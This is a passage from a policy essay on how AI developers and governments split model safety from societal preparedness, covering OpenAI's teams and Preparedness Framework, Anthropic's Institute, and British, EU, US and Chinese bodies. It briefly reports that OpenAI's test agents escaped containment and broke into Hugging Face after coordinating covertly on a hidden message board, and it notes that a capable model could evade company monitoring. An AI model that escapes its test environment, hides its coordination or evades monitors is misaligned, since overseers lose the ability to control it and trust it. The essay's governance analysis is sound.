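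Some failures also occur almost everywhere a model is used. If a model tends to deceive whoever supervises it, every office that uses it has the problem, and the developer is best placed to fix it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not working for a customer, so a customer's surroundings could not have been at fault. A defender of the sociotechnical view could fairly answer that the test environment was also a setting, and that it failed to contain the agents. But engineers trying to prevent another break-in would still have to study why the agents attempted this one.

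System safety also has limits when the technology is so general. One of its main methods, System Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with a list of losses to avoid and then looks for actions that could lead to them. Valenzuela and Harding report that the analysts must already know which losses they care about and must have some control over the system. These conditions are much harder to meet for a chatbot that people use for millions of purposes than for a train door. Nobody could analyse all of the chatbot's settings one by one, so some of the work has to start from the model.

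The objection is most convincing as a warning to specialists. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) addresses AI researchers who want a technical field so clearly beneficial that they need not worry about company ethics or geopolitics. He says that no field, including alignment, meets that standard. A researcher can accept this and still specialise in alignment, as long as somebody tracks how companies use the results.

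### Two research communities

In practice, researchers have divided into "AI safety" and "AI ethics", a different split from the one between preparing society and making AI systems safe. People who work on AI safety mostly study control, robustness and catastrophic risk, while those who work on AI ethics study fairness, accountability and the harm that AI already does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write papers together.

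Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. Their network of authors included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

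They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. If this figure covers only the 1,233 authors who wrote purely about safety and the 1,003 who wrote purely about ethics, about 51% of randomly chosen pairs would be within one camp, so the separation looks substantial. Chains of up to five co-authorship links also connected fewer safety–ethics pairs than chance would predict (16.9%, against 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random).

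The method somewhat exaggerates the divide. It labels authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who have only written together always get the same label. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% were labelled mixed, which suggests that interest in both subjects is more common than the 83.1% figure implies.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1%. (The abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.) However, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. So most of this concentration comes from how scientists generally collaborate, with a few very productive people at the centre, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

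Ethics researchers argue that speculation about future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller think both groups give governments an incomplete picture. They criticise the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* for largely neglecting bias and fairness, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics for offering few technical solutions and omitting long-term catastrophic risks. Their criticism of the safety report is a little unfair, since it had a section on bias.

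The sociotechnical side can leave out risks that come from AI itself. Kroll and colleagues, for example, reject questions about risk "from AI" or from hypothetical future inventions, arguing that such questions draw attention away from real systems. That position was easier to defend before AI agents began breaking out of their tests. Their analysis of rushed work and ignored warnings could help explain such incidents, but only alongside research on why the agents behave as they do.

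Societal preparedness differs from both AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers often work on the model itself, for instance by removing bias from its training data, and the conferences in the sample are mostly about machine learning. Someone who plans how a hospital would run without computers, or how a bank could recover a stolen payment, would probably publish elsewhere and appear in neither group. Bringing safety and ethics researchers together would still leave out many of the people who have to prepare society.

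## How AI companies have divided the work

An AI company has to decide who works on its models, who works on the models' effects on society, and which of these people can delay a release. OpenAI has reorganised this work several times.

### OpenAI's teams

In December 2023, OpenAI divided its trust and safety work among its Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). A separate team, AGI Readiness, advised the company's executives and board. The table also includes Mission Alignment, which later took over some of AGI Readiness's projects.

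| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety Systems** | Releasing current models safely | Its head left in July 2026, as OpenAI merged safety with research. |
| **Superalignment** | Aligning AI that surpasses humans | OpenAI folded it into wider research in May 2024. |
| **Preparedness** | Testing models for catastrophic risks before release | It lost its head in summer 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies. |
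| **AGI Readiness** | Judging whether OpenAI and the world were ready for more capable AI | OpenAI split it up in October 2024. |
| **Mission Alignment** | Keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026. |

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024) reported its end along with the resignation of Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI later disbanded the mission alignment team, which had replaced part of AGI Readiness, and the team's leader became "chief futurist" (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). In July 2026, the company merged safety and research under one vice-president (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Its head of ethics left the following month after less than a year in the job (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO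 refresh*, 2026).

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team came closest to covering both tasks. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, its leader, Miles Brundage, distinguished the company's readiness to look after increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating companies like OpenAI. He thought that OpenAI, the other leading developers and the world were all unready. He had already told OpenAI's executives and board where he thought the company fell short, and he expected to do more for the world's readiness from outside the company.

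When Brundage left, the team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist and the other members joined various teams. Nobody took over the whole question of whether the world was ready for transformative AI. By November 2026, the menu on OpenAI's *Safety* page listed economic research under "Research" and had a separate heading for safety.

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about what counts as a team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams as part of "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its own story to say that only the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had changed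 jobs. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Nobody disputes that separate leaders now cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself, and that all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

One advantage of this arrangement, as The Next Web points out, is that a specialist who sits with the engineers can get something changed, while a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. But some dangers fall within more than one specialist's area. OpenAI's safety policy warns that a model good at both hacking and working alone could evade the monitoring the company relies on to track all its other risks. Jain, or someone on her staff, now has to notice such combinations.

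The Preparedness team has changed lead­ers more than once.

Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023, and the company moved him to another job the next year, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Scandinaro stayed for about five months. A government that plans its defences around what a company will disclose may have to start again with new people at the company each year.

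### What OpenAI means by preparedness

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy the team worked under, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

OpenAI tracks a capability this closely only if the risk passes five tests. The table illustrates the tests with a virus and political propaganda, though OpenAI does not itself go through them one by one for propaganda.

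| Test | A novice makes a known virus with a model's help | AI propaganda erodes trust in elections |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable route | The novice releases the virus. | A disputed result leads to widespread violence. |
| **Measurable:** tests of the model can track the danger | Experts check whether the model can solve laboratory problems. | Testers can measure changes of opinion, but not what they do to a country. |
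| **Severe:** thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An epidemic could easily be this bad. | It might be, but the share due to AI would be hard to establish. |
| **Net new:** the harm was not possible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | A novice could not have made the virus. | Propaganda is old, but AI makes it much cheaper. |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it | The virus may spread before anyone can stop it. | The damage builds up slowly, and people have time to respond. |

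These tests suit a company that must decide whether to release a model, but they tend to exclude harms that depend on how society reacts. Gradual disempowerment, for example, might be irremediable, but no test of a single model could measure it. Fraud also rarely qualifies. The phishing campaign that cost its victims $10 million would have to happen 20,000 times to cause $200 billion in damage, and banks can recover some of the money.

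OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, partly because it thought many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that society has to respond but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The first version of the framework had defined a Critical model as one able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. thezvi has the better argument about such a model, because it could persuade the voters, judges and journalists on whom society's response would depend.

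The subject returned in 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers "harmful manipulation" but calls OpenAI's approach exploratory and sets no levels of risk. Persuasion therefore has no threshold that would delay a model, even though AI has already raised donations much more effectively than professional canvassers. OpenAI prefers to monitor how people use a model after release. It also bans the use of its products for political manipulation and supports a scheme for labelling where images and videos come from.

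The *Preparedness Framework* includes some measures for societal preparedness. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI should contribute to better public policy and preparation for pandemics. If one reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, it should contribute to better tools for defence. The framework sets no amount or deadline for either contribution, but it describes safeguards in detail over several pages.

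### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has since taken up much of the societal work. In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who heads the Foundation's resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team had believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. The Foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle".

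Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which killed workers and bystanders until people developed insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national safety code. He chose four areas to start with:

- **Biology:** detecting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment, indoor air and medicines.
- **Cybersecurity:** protecting important organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves against AI.
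- **Model safety:** independent testing, ways to verify that companies deploy models safely, and research on alignment.
- **Young people:** research on how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

Model safety fits the comparison with electricity, which covers circuit breakers built into the equipment as well as safety codes, even though it looks out of place in a list about society. The Foundation seems to divide the work by who does it. OpenAI's employees make OpenAI's models safe, and the Foundation pays outsiders to do the rest, including checking models. This is a sensible way to organise grants, but it makes the total for "resilience" a poor measure of spending on societal preparedness.

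A separate programme covers jobs. Zaremba says the economic effects are part of resilience in the broad sense but are too large to handle with the rest. The four areas do not include persuasion, which OpenAI had described as a problem for society, or the concentration of power. The Foundation plans to add more areas later, as it apparently did with cybersecurity, which was not on its initial list in March.

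### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 by combining three research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs and the economy. The Institute is also starting work on forecasting AI progress and studying how AI will affect the legal system. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads the Institute.

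Anthropic did not move alignment research into the Institute. The interpretability team and the researchers who trained Claude on ethical advice belong to the technical side. Anthropic has therefore separated the people who try to change the model's behaviour from those who study its effects, but has put the people who test its most dangerous abilities with the economists. This arrangement makes sense if the Institute is to warn society, because a hospital preparing for cyberattacks has more need to know what the next model can do than how engineers trained it.

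Zoë Hitzig, who previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economic research to model training. If her colleagues found, for instance, that clerks lost the ability to spot false invoices when an agent did all the checking, developers could train the agent to ask clerks more questions.

Google DeepMind's researchers have left more of the societal work to outsiders. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their technical plan, and Weidinger and colleagues assigned tests of AI's effects on society to governments and other outside bodies. Outside testing avoids having a company evaluate its own products, but the outside bodies would need Google to provide information about how people use its products.

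### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, appoints the group and makes the final decision. The *Preparedness Framework* says that the group cannot "filibuster", so management can go ahead without it. The board can reverse the decision, and OpenAI (2025) told governments that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

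OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. Smaller runs and work on products continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

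The pause was partial, but it was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety, and it cost the company money. New monitoring adds an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. If the monitors raise an alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, or they must pause the run. The pause and the new monitoring show that thresholds can affect what engineers do.

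Management can also change the thresholds. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, after it had started to worry about Astra. There may be good reasons to revise rules that mostly date from 2023, but a company that revises a rule just as it becomes burdensome should expect people to read the new version closely.

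Nothing comparable exists for a society that isn't ready. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's abilities, the risks they create, the safeguards, and the danger that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require the group to consider whether hospitals have installed their security updates or whether banks can reverse fraudulent payments. A model could therefore pass the same review whether emergency security teams were coping or overwhelmed.

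In principle, the OpenAI Foundation could change this. The committee that oversees safety is part of the Foundation's board, according to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the Foundation also runs the resilience programme. For example, if the programme's grantees reported that water companies needed three more months to protect their systems, the committee could delay a model by that long, but neither framework requires it to ask the grantees.

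Anthropic promised in its announcement that what the Institute learns will inform how the whole company acts. This gives the Institute influence, but Anthropic didn't mention any power to delay a model. The Frontier Red Team may have more influence than the economists, because its results bear directly on whether a model is safe to release.

### How much money there is

Bret Taylor, chair of the OpenAI Foundation, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it expected to spend at least $1 billion in the following year on jobs, resilience, community programmes and curing diseases. Its longer-term pledge of $25 billion covers diseases and resilience, but he did not say how much would go to each. By June the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

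The grants are 65 times as large as the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, so they could transform a field that has so little funding. But they equal little more than one day's sales for OpenAI, whose sales had reached a rate of more than $40 billion a year by August, or about $110 million a day. Some of the money will also go to model safety.

Technical work can easily cost more than resilience grants. If the affected parts of training cost $1 billion a year, a figure invented for illustration, adding 20% for the new monitoring would cost $200 million, more than all the grants announced by June. The company must pay for the monitoring to train the model, while the Foundation chooses how much to give in grants.

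The Anthropic Institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Clark said he had "no concerns" about research funding. Thirty people can do a lot of research on jobs and the law, but they cannot retrain a country's clerks or repair its hospitals' computers, and Anthropic does not suggest they will.

### Should a company study its own effects?

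Anthropic's main argument for doing this research itself is that some of the necessary information is available only to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They can test models before release and see what people ask for. No outsider could have given OpenAI's warning about Astra, for example. OpenAI published it the day after concluding that it could not rule out critical abilities, and more than three weeks before confirming the result.

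In 2024, Brundage placed less value on inside knowledge. He accepted that he would lose some information by leaving, but saw no large gap between what the laboratories had and what the public could use. That argument is weaker now that companies may keep their most capable models internal for weeks or months before release.

A company can have the data without anyone looking at it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months and left notes for one another on a message board that employees did not know about. Forlini reports that OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Hugging Face's chief executive called keeping track of agents' logs "101", meaning that it is a basic part of monitoring them.

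Developers also see only part of what happens. In the accounts office example, the developer can see that someone asked for a letter about new bank details, but the bank sees the payment and the firm discovers the fraud. A study of how much money fraudsters steal with such letters would need all three sets of records. The companies' argument is therefore a better reason for them to share data with researchers than to do the research alone.

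The conflict of interest can mislead readers even if every published study is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers finish ten studies of its effects on jobs, and five have favorable results. The company publishes those five and three of the others, holding back two because they reveal too much about its customers. Of the published studies, 63% are favorable, compared with 50% of all ten. This can happen even when the company has a sound reason for holding back the two studies.

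Brundage gave bias and limits on publishing as reasons for leaving OpenAI. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's rules, but the limits had become too restrictive for him. He also found that when someone in the industry warned about rapid progress, people dismissed it as hype. He thought that policy research benefits from being done outside a company more often than technical safety work does, but that companies still need some people inside to argue for good policies.

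Anthropic has reduced the problem a little by keeping the Institute separate from its public policy team, which tries to influence governments. Anton Korinek, one of the Institute's economists, is on leave from the University of Virginia, so he has a job to return to if he falls out with the company. But the Institute's staff still work for Anthropic. While Anthropic was suing 17 federal agencies, the Institute was planning research on AI and the rule of law, and readers may wonder how freely it could publish a finding that helped the government's case.

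The OpenAI Foundation can pay people who don't work for OpenAI, which should make it easier for them to publish bad news. But the Foundation is not fully independent, because its money comes through OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and an OpenAI co-founder runs its resilience programme. This matters most for model safety, where the Foundation wants to support independent institutions that evaluate models, presumably including OpenAI's. An evaluator that depended on these grants might hesitate to publish a damaging report about OpenAI.

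Brundage now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* profile. An outside institute can publish without the permission that company researchers need, but it lacks their access to unreleased models and can test one only with the developer's permission.

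## How governments have divided the work

Unlike an outside institute, a government can require developers by law to open their models to inspection. It also runs benefit offices, schools and emergency services, so it can directly do a good deal to prepare society. Britain, the European Union (EU), the United States and China have all made somebody responsible for checking advanced models. It is much less clear who should deal with the models' effects on society, and Britain changed its answer several times in 2026.

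### Britain's AI Security Institute

In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests AI models. Its purpose, according to *Our Research Agenda*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. The new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. Societal resilience stayed on the research agenda, alongside computer crime and autonomous AI, even though the new name suggests a narrower job. AISI's Societal Resilience Team monitors where people use advanced AI and assesses the risks for the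 government. AISI also wants the team to propose measures for regulators and users as well as AI companies. The institute pays for seed grants and agreed in May 2026 to work with Microsoft on resilience research.

AISI therefore does some of both tasks, but on the societal side it can only advise. If AISI found that hospitals relied too heavily on one model, it would be up to the health service to change what hospitals buy.

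It also has little power over developers. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Companies can decline that help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements existed for such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

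In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. AISI has the staff that the inspectors lacked, but without a similar law it depends on developers to give it access.

### Who looks after jobs in Britain

In January 2026 the UK government set up an AI and Future of Work Unit in its science and technology department. Civil Service World's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* reports that the unit was meant to coordinate action by the Treasury and the departments for work, education and business. When the unit started, the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions, as the government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledged.

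When a member of the House of Lords asked in February about speeding up AISI's research into threats to economic stability, Lord Leong replied for the government that the institute was supporting the new unit.

Five months after its launch, the unit became part of a larger body. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a research organisation, modelled on AISI, that the Treasury and the science department would own jointly. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs it. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate. The institute is also exploring what data it could use from the tax authority and the national statistics office. Tax records could show things that AI developers can't see, such as when clerks in an accounts office stop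 earning.

The AI Economics Institute leaves policymaking to government departments. It soon lost one of its two parent departments. By 22 July Burnham, who had just taken office, had disbanded the science department, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. His government also created a minister for the future of work.

On 24 November Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how it was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), cited the AI Economics Institute, which had just received another £23 million, and a government AI Taskforce. It also described free AI training, with a target of 10 million workers by 2030, and a scheme for more than 400,000 young people. Such training will help only if AI leaves enough jobs for people to take.

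When asked on another occasion about AI's potential effect on employment, the employment minister, Diana Johnson, said that DWP had made "no current assessment" of it and that the government was planning for a range of outcomes. PoliticsHome suspects that officials are doing more modelling than ministers want to admit, for fear of alarming voters. Departments can at least test their policies against a common set of five AI scenarios, which the Government Office for Science published in July (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

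Scenarios are useful only if somebody plans for the bad ones, and Freedman (2026) argues in *What's Plan B?* that nobody has. His example is a recent report on youth unemployment by the former minister Alan Milburn, which acknowledges that AI could have a big effect but assumes that there will be plenty of jobs. Liz Kendall, the cabinet minister responsible for AI until the summer, also thinks that Britain is unprepared for AI's social and economic effects. She calls jobs "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern" than existential risk. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has also published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026).

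Freedman's criticism seems fair. The government has a body that studies the problem and several that train people, but it has no public plan for what to do if training isn't enough.

### An attack on the benefits department

On Friday 27 November attackers hit DWP's computer systems. Burnham told MPs the following Monday that the speed and nature of the attack showed the attackers had used AI tools. His account, in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), was fairly encouraging. Staff followed a plan they had rehearsed and took services offline as a precaution. Regular payments continued, and there was no evidence at that point that the attackers had taken personal data.

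In its response, Britain divides this part of the work between DWP, which has to organise an expert review of its own defences, and the head of the civil service, who has to arrange a rapid review of every other department's. Parliament is considering a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would set tougher rules for health, energy, water, data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers, including a requirement to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

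The bill does not cover government services, though the government has promised an amendment committing it to review whether they should be covered. For now, a water company would face stricter rules than the department attackers had just hit, which millions of people rely on for their income.

DWP's position is also awkward because, if AI put large numbers of people out of work, they would claim benefits from it through these same systems. A government that prepared separately for cyberattacks and for unemployment could miss the possibility of both in one month. That combination is plausible. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants the country to be ready within two years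 for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure.

Some of the preparation now falls to individuals. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". The advice is sensible and costs little to follow for anyone with savings to divide, but it doesn't help people whose money runs out before their next benefit payment.

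### Who joins the two tasks in Britain

Burnham has moved much of the work to the centre of government. In July, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet. The AI Taskforce, which directs the government's overall AI strategy, is also based there. Narayan leads the Taskforce and attends cabinet. In November, Burnham added a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

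This has already given the people who test models a direct route to Burnham. On 29 November AISI wrote to him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, that this was speeding up development, and that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. A technical institute inside a junior department might have waited months for such attention.

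The same arrangement is less certain to help with the rest of society. The Taskforce's stated job is to transform public services and unlock growth, largely by getting the public sector to adopt AI. Narayan therefore has to both promote AI and listen to warnings about it. He may do both well, but falling behind on an adoption target would give him a reason to hope the warnings are exaggerated.

The autumn Budget gives a rough idea of priorities. The table combines the main security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) with the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute.

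| Purpose | New money | Share of these items |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and treating dangerous diseases | £165 million | 38% |
| Finding and blocking cyberattacks | £130 million | 30% |
| AISI's testing and research | £120 million | 27% |
| Research on AI and the economy | £23 million | 5% |

Britain pays to protect society as well as to test AI, and protection against disease and cyberattacks gets almost two and a half times as much as AISI. The neglected area is slow economic change. The comparison is a little unfair there, because the £23 million pays only for research, while job centres, colleges and benefits have much larger ordinary budgets. But those budgets already existed, and nobody drew them up with transformative AI in mind.

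The disease programme also depends heavily on the companies whose models create some of the danger. The state is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but the lab's dependence on them raises the same worry as the OpenAI Foundation's grants to evaluators.

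Britain's international plans lean further towards technical safety. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts its summit in November 2027. His four proposed guardrails cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good, but not jobs. The summit is a year away, about twice the time open-weight models have recently taken to catch up in cybersecurity, and Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for it.

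### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal powers over developers. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy on copyright. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, including by trying to attack them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

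The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises this through its AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $40 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate by then, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

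The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after agents from both companies got out of their test environments. The AI Act could make this difficult because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in an isolated test. The Commission could respond that the exemption does not apply because the incident involved a real company, Hugging Face.

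"Systemic risk" could arguably include slow social harm, such as the disappearance of clerical work, because the definition covers foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". But the risk has to come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, and the provider has to be able to do something about it. Suppose five companies each sell a payment agent that replaces a fifth of Europe's accounts clerks. No single provider could prevent the loss, because if the Commission took one agent off the market, the other four companies would sell more of theirs.

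The Commission's code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, also focuses on sudden dangers. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these, manipulation is the closest to a slow social harm. The list omits unemployment and the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

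National governments have to deal with unemployment themselves. The EU treaties let the Union fund and encourage job schemes and disaster planning, but not harmonise national laws on them. A European fund helps workers who lose their jobs in large restructurings, but it normally requires at least 200 redundancies within a few months, in one company or in one industry and region. The closure of a car factory can easily meet that condition, but ten thousand small firms each deciding not to replace a retiring clerk probably can't, because nobody has been made redundant.

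Civil protection works similarly. When a flood or fire overwhelms one country, the Commission helps coordinate rescue teams and supplies from others, but national authorities remain in charge. The Commission has separate departments for digital policy, employment and civil protection, so the commissioners, who meet every week, are probably the first people to see the work of all three together.

### The United States

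In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like its British counterpart, no longer has "safety" in its name. The department told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test for demonstrable risks, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published the following month, made a different department, the Department of Labor, responsible for workers. It asked the department to set up a research hub on AI and the labour market and, where appropriate, to use existing money to retrain people who lost their jobs to AI. As in Britain, this gives someone the job of studying the problem. But the states run unemployment insurance, under federal rules, so if the hub's researchers saw a crisis coming, 50 states would have to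 change the benefits they pay.

States have also made laws about the models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which handles earthquakes and wildfires. Laws rarely send reports of a model's failures directly to people who prepare for disasters and who can, for example, warn a hospital.

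The Californian law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hundred separate frauds of $10 million each would not qualify, although together they would cause $1 billion in damage.

The best diagnosis of everyday dependence on AI is *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Pendleton and his colleagues argue that American power, water, transport and telephone companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe to depend on. They see a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The stakes are higher now, because a failure in an AI that controls a water system could leave a city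 without water, whereas a mistaken fraud alert from a bank's AI is a nuisance.

Pendleton and colleagues stress that AI and the electricity grid depend on each other. AI helps to manage the grid, and the data centres that run the AI need electricity from it. If a grid operator used an AI service to restore power after a storm, and the storm had cut off the data centre running that service, batteries and generators would keep it going for a while. After that, the operator would need the AI to restore power, but the AI could not run until the data centre had power again.

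They also expect AI to replace many of the people who could step in when something goes wrong. The division between departments does damage here. When a control-room operator is made redundant, a labour department sees someone who needs a new job, while an energy regulator might see that the grid has lost its manual backup. Keeping the operator on for emergencies would be cheaper than training a replacement during a blackout.

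Pendleton and colleagues want action now, before companies have built AI so deeply into their systems that changes become too expensive. Their recommendations are for every branch of federal and state government, for businesses and for non-governmental bodies. This is a realistic list of those who control America's infrastructure, but it leaves open which of them should act first.

### China

China has never separated the safety of models from social stability to the same degree. Since 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration, which leads this work, also polices the internet, and its rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". The regulator therefore considers how a model might affect society, but mainly whether it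 might cause political trouble for the government. That is a different aim from protecting the public, and a model could pass the assessment while helping an official silence complaints.

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an ambitious economic plan called "AI Plus", which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the same plan, the State Council tells officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. Putting both instructions in one document is sensible, but the adoption target is likely to get more attention, because local officials can count smart devices much more easily than the jobs that would have existed without them.

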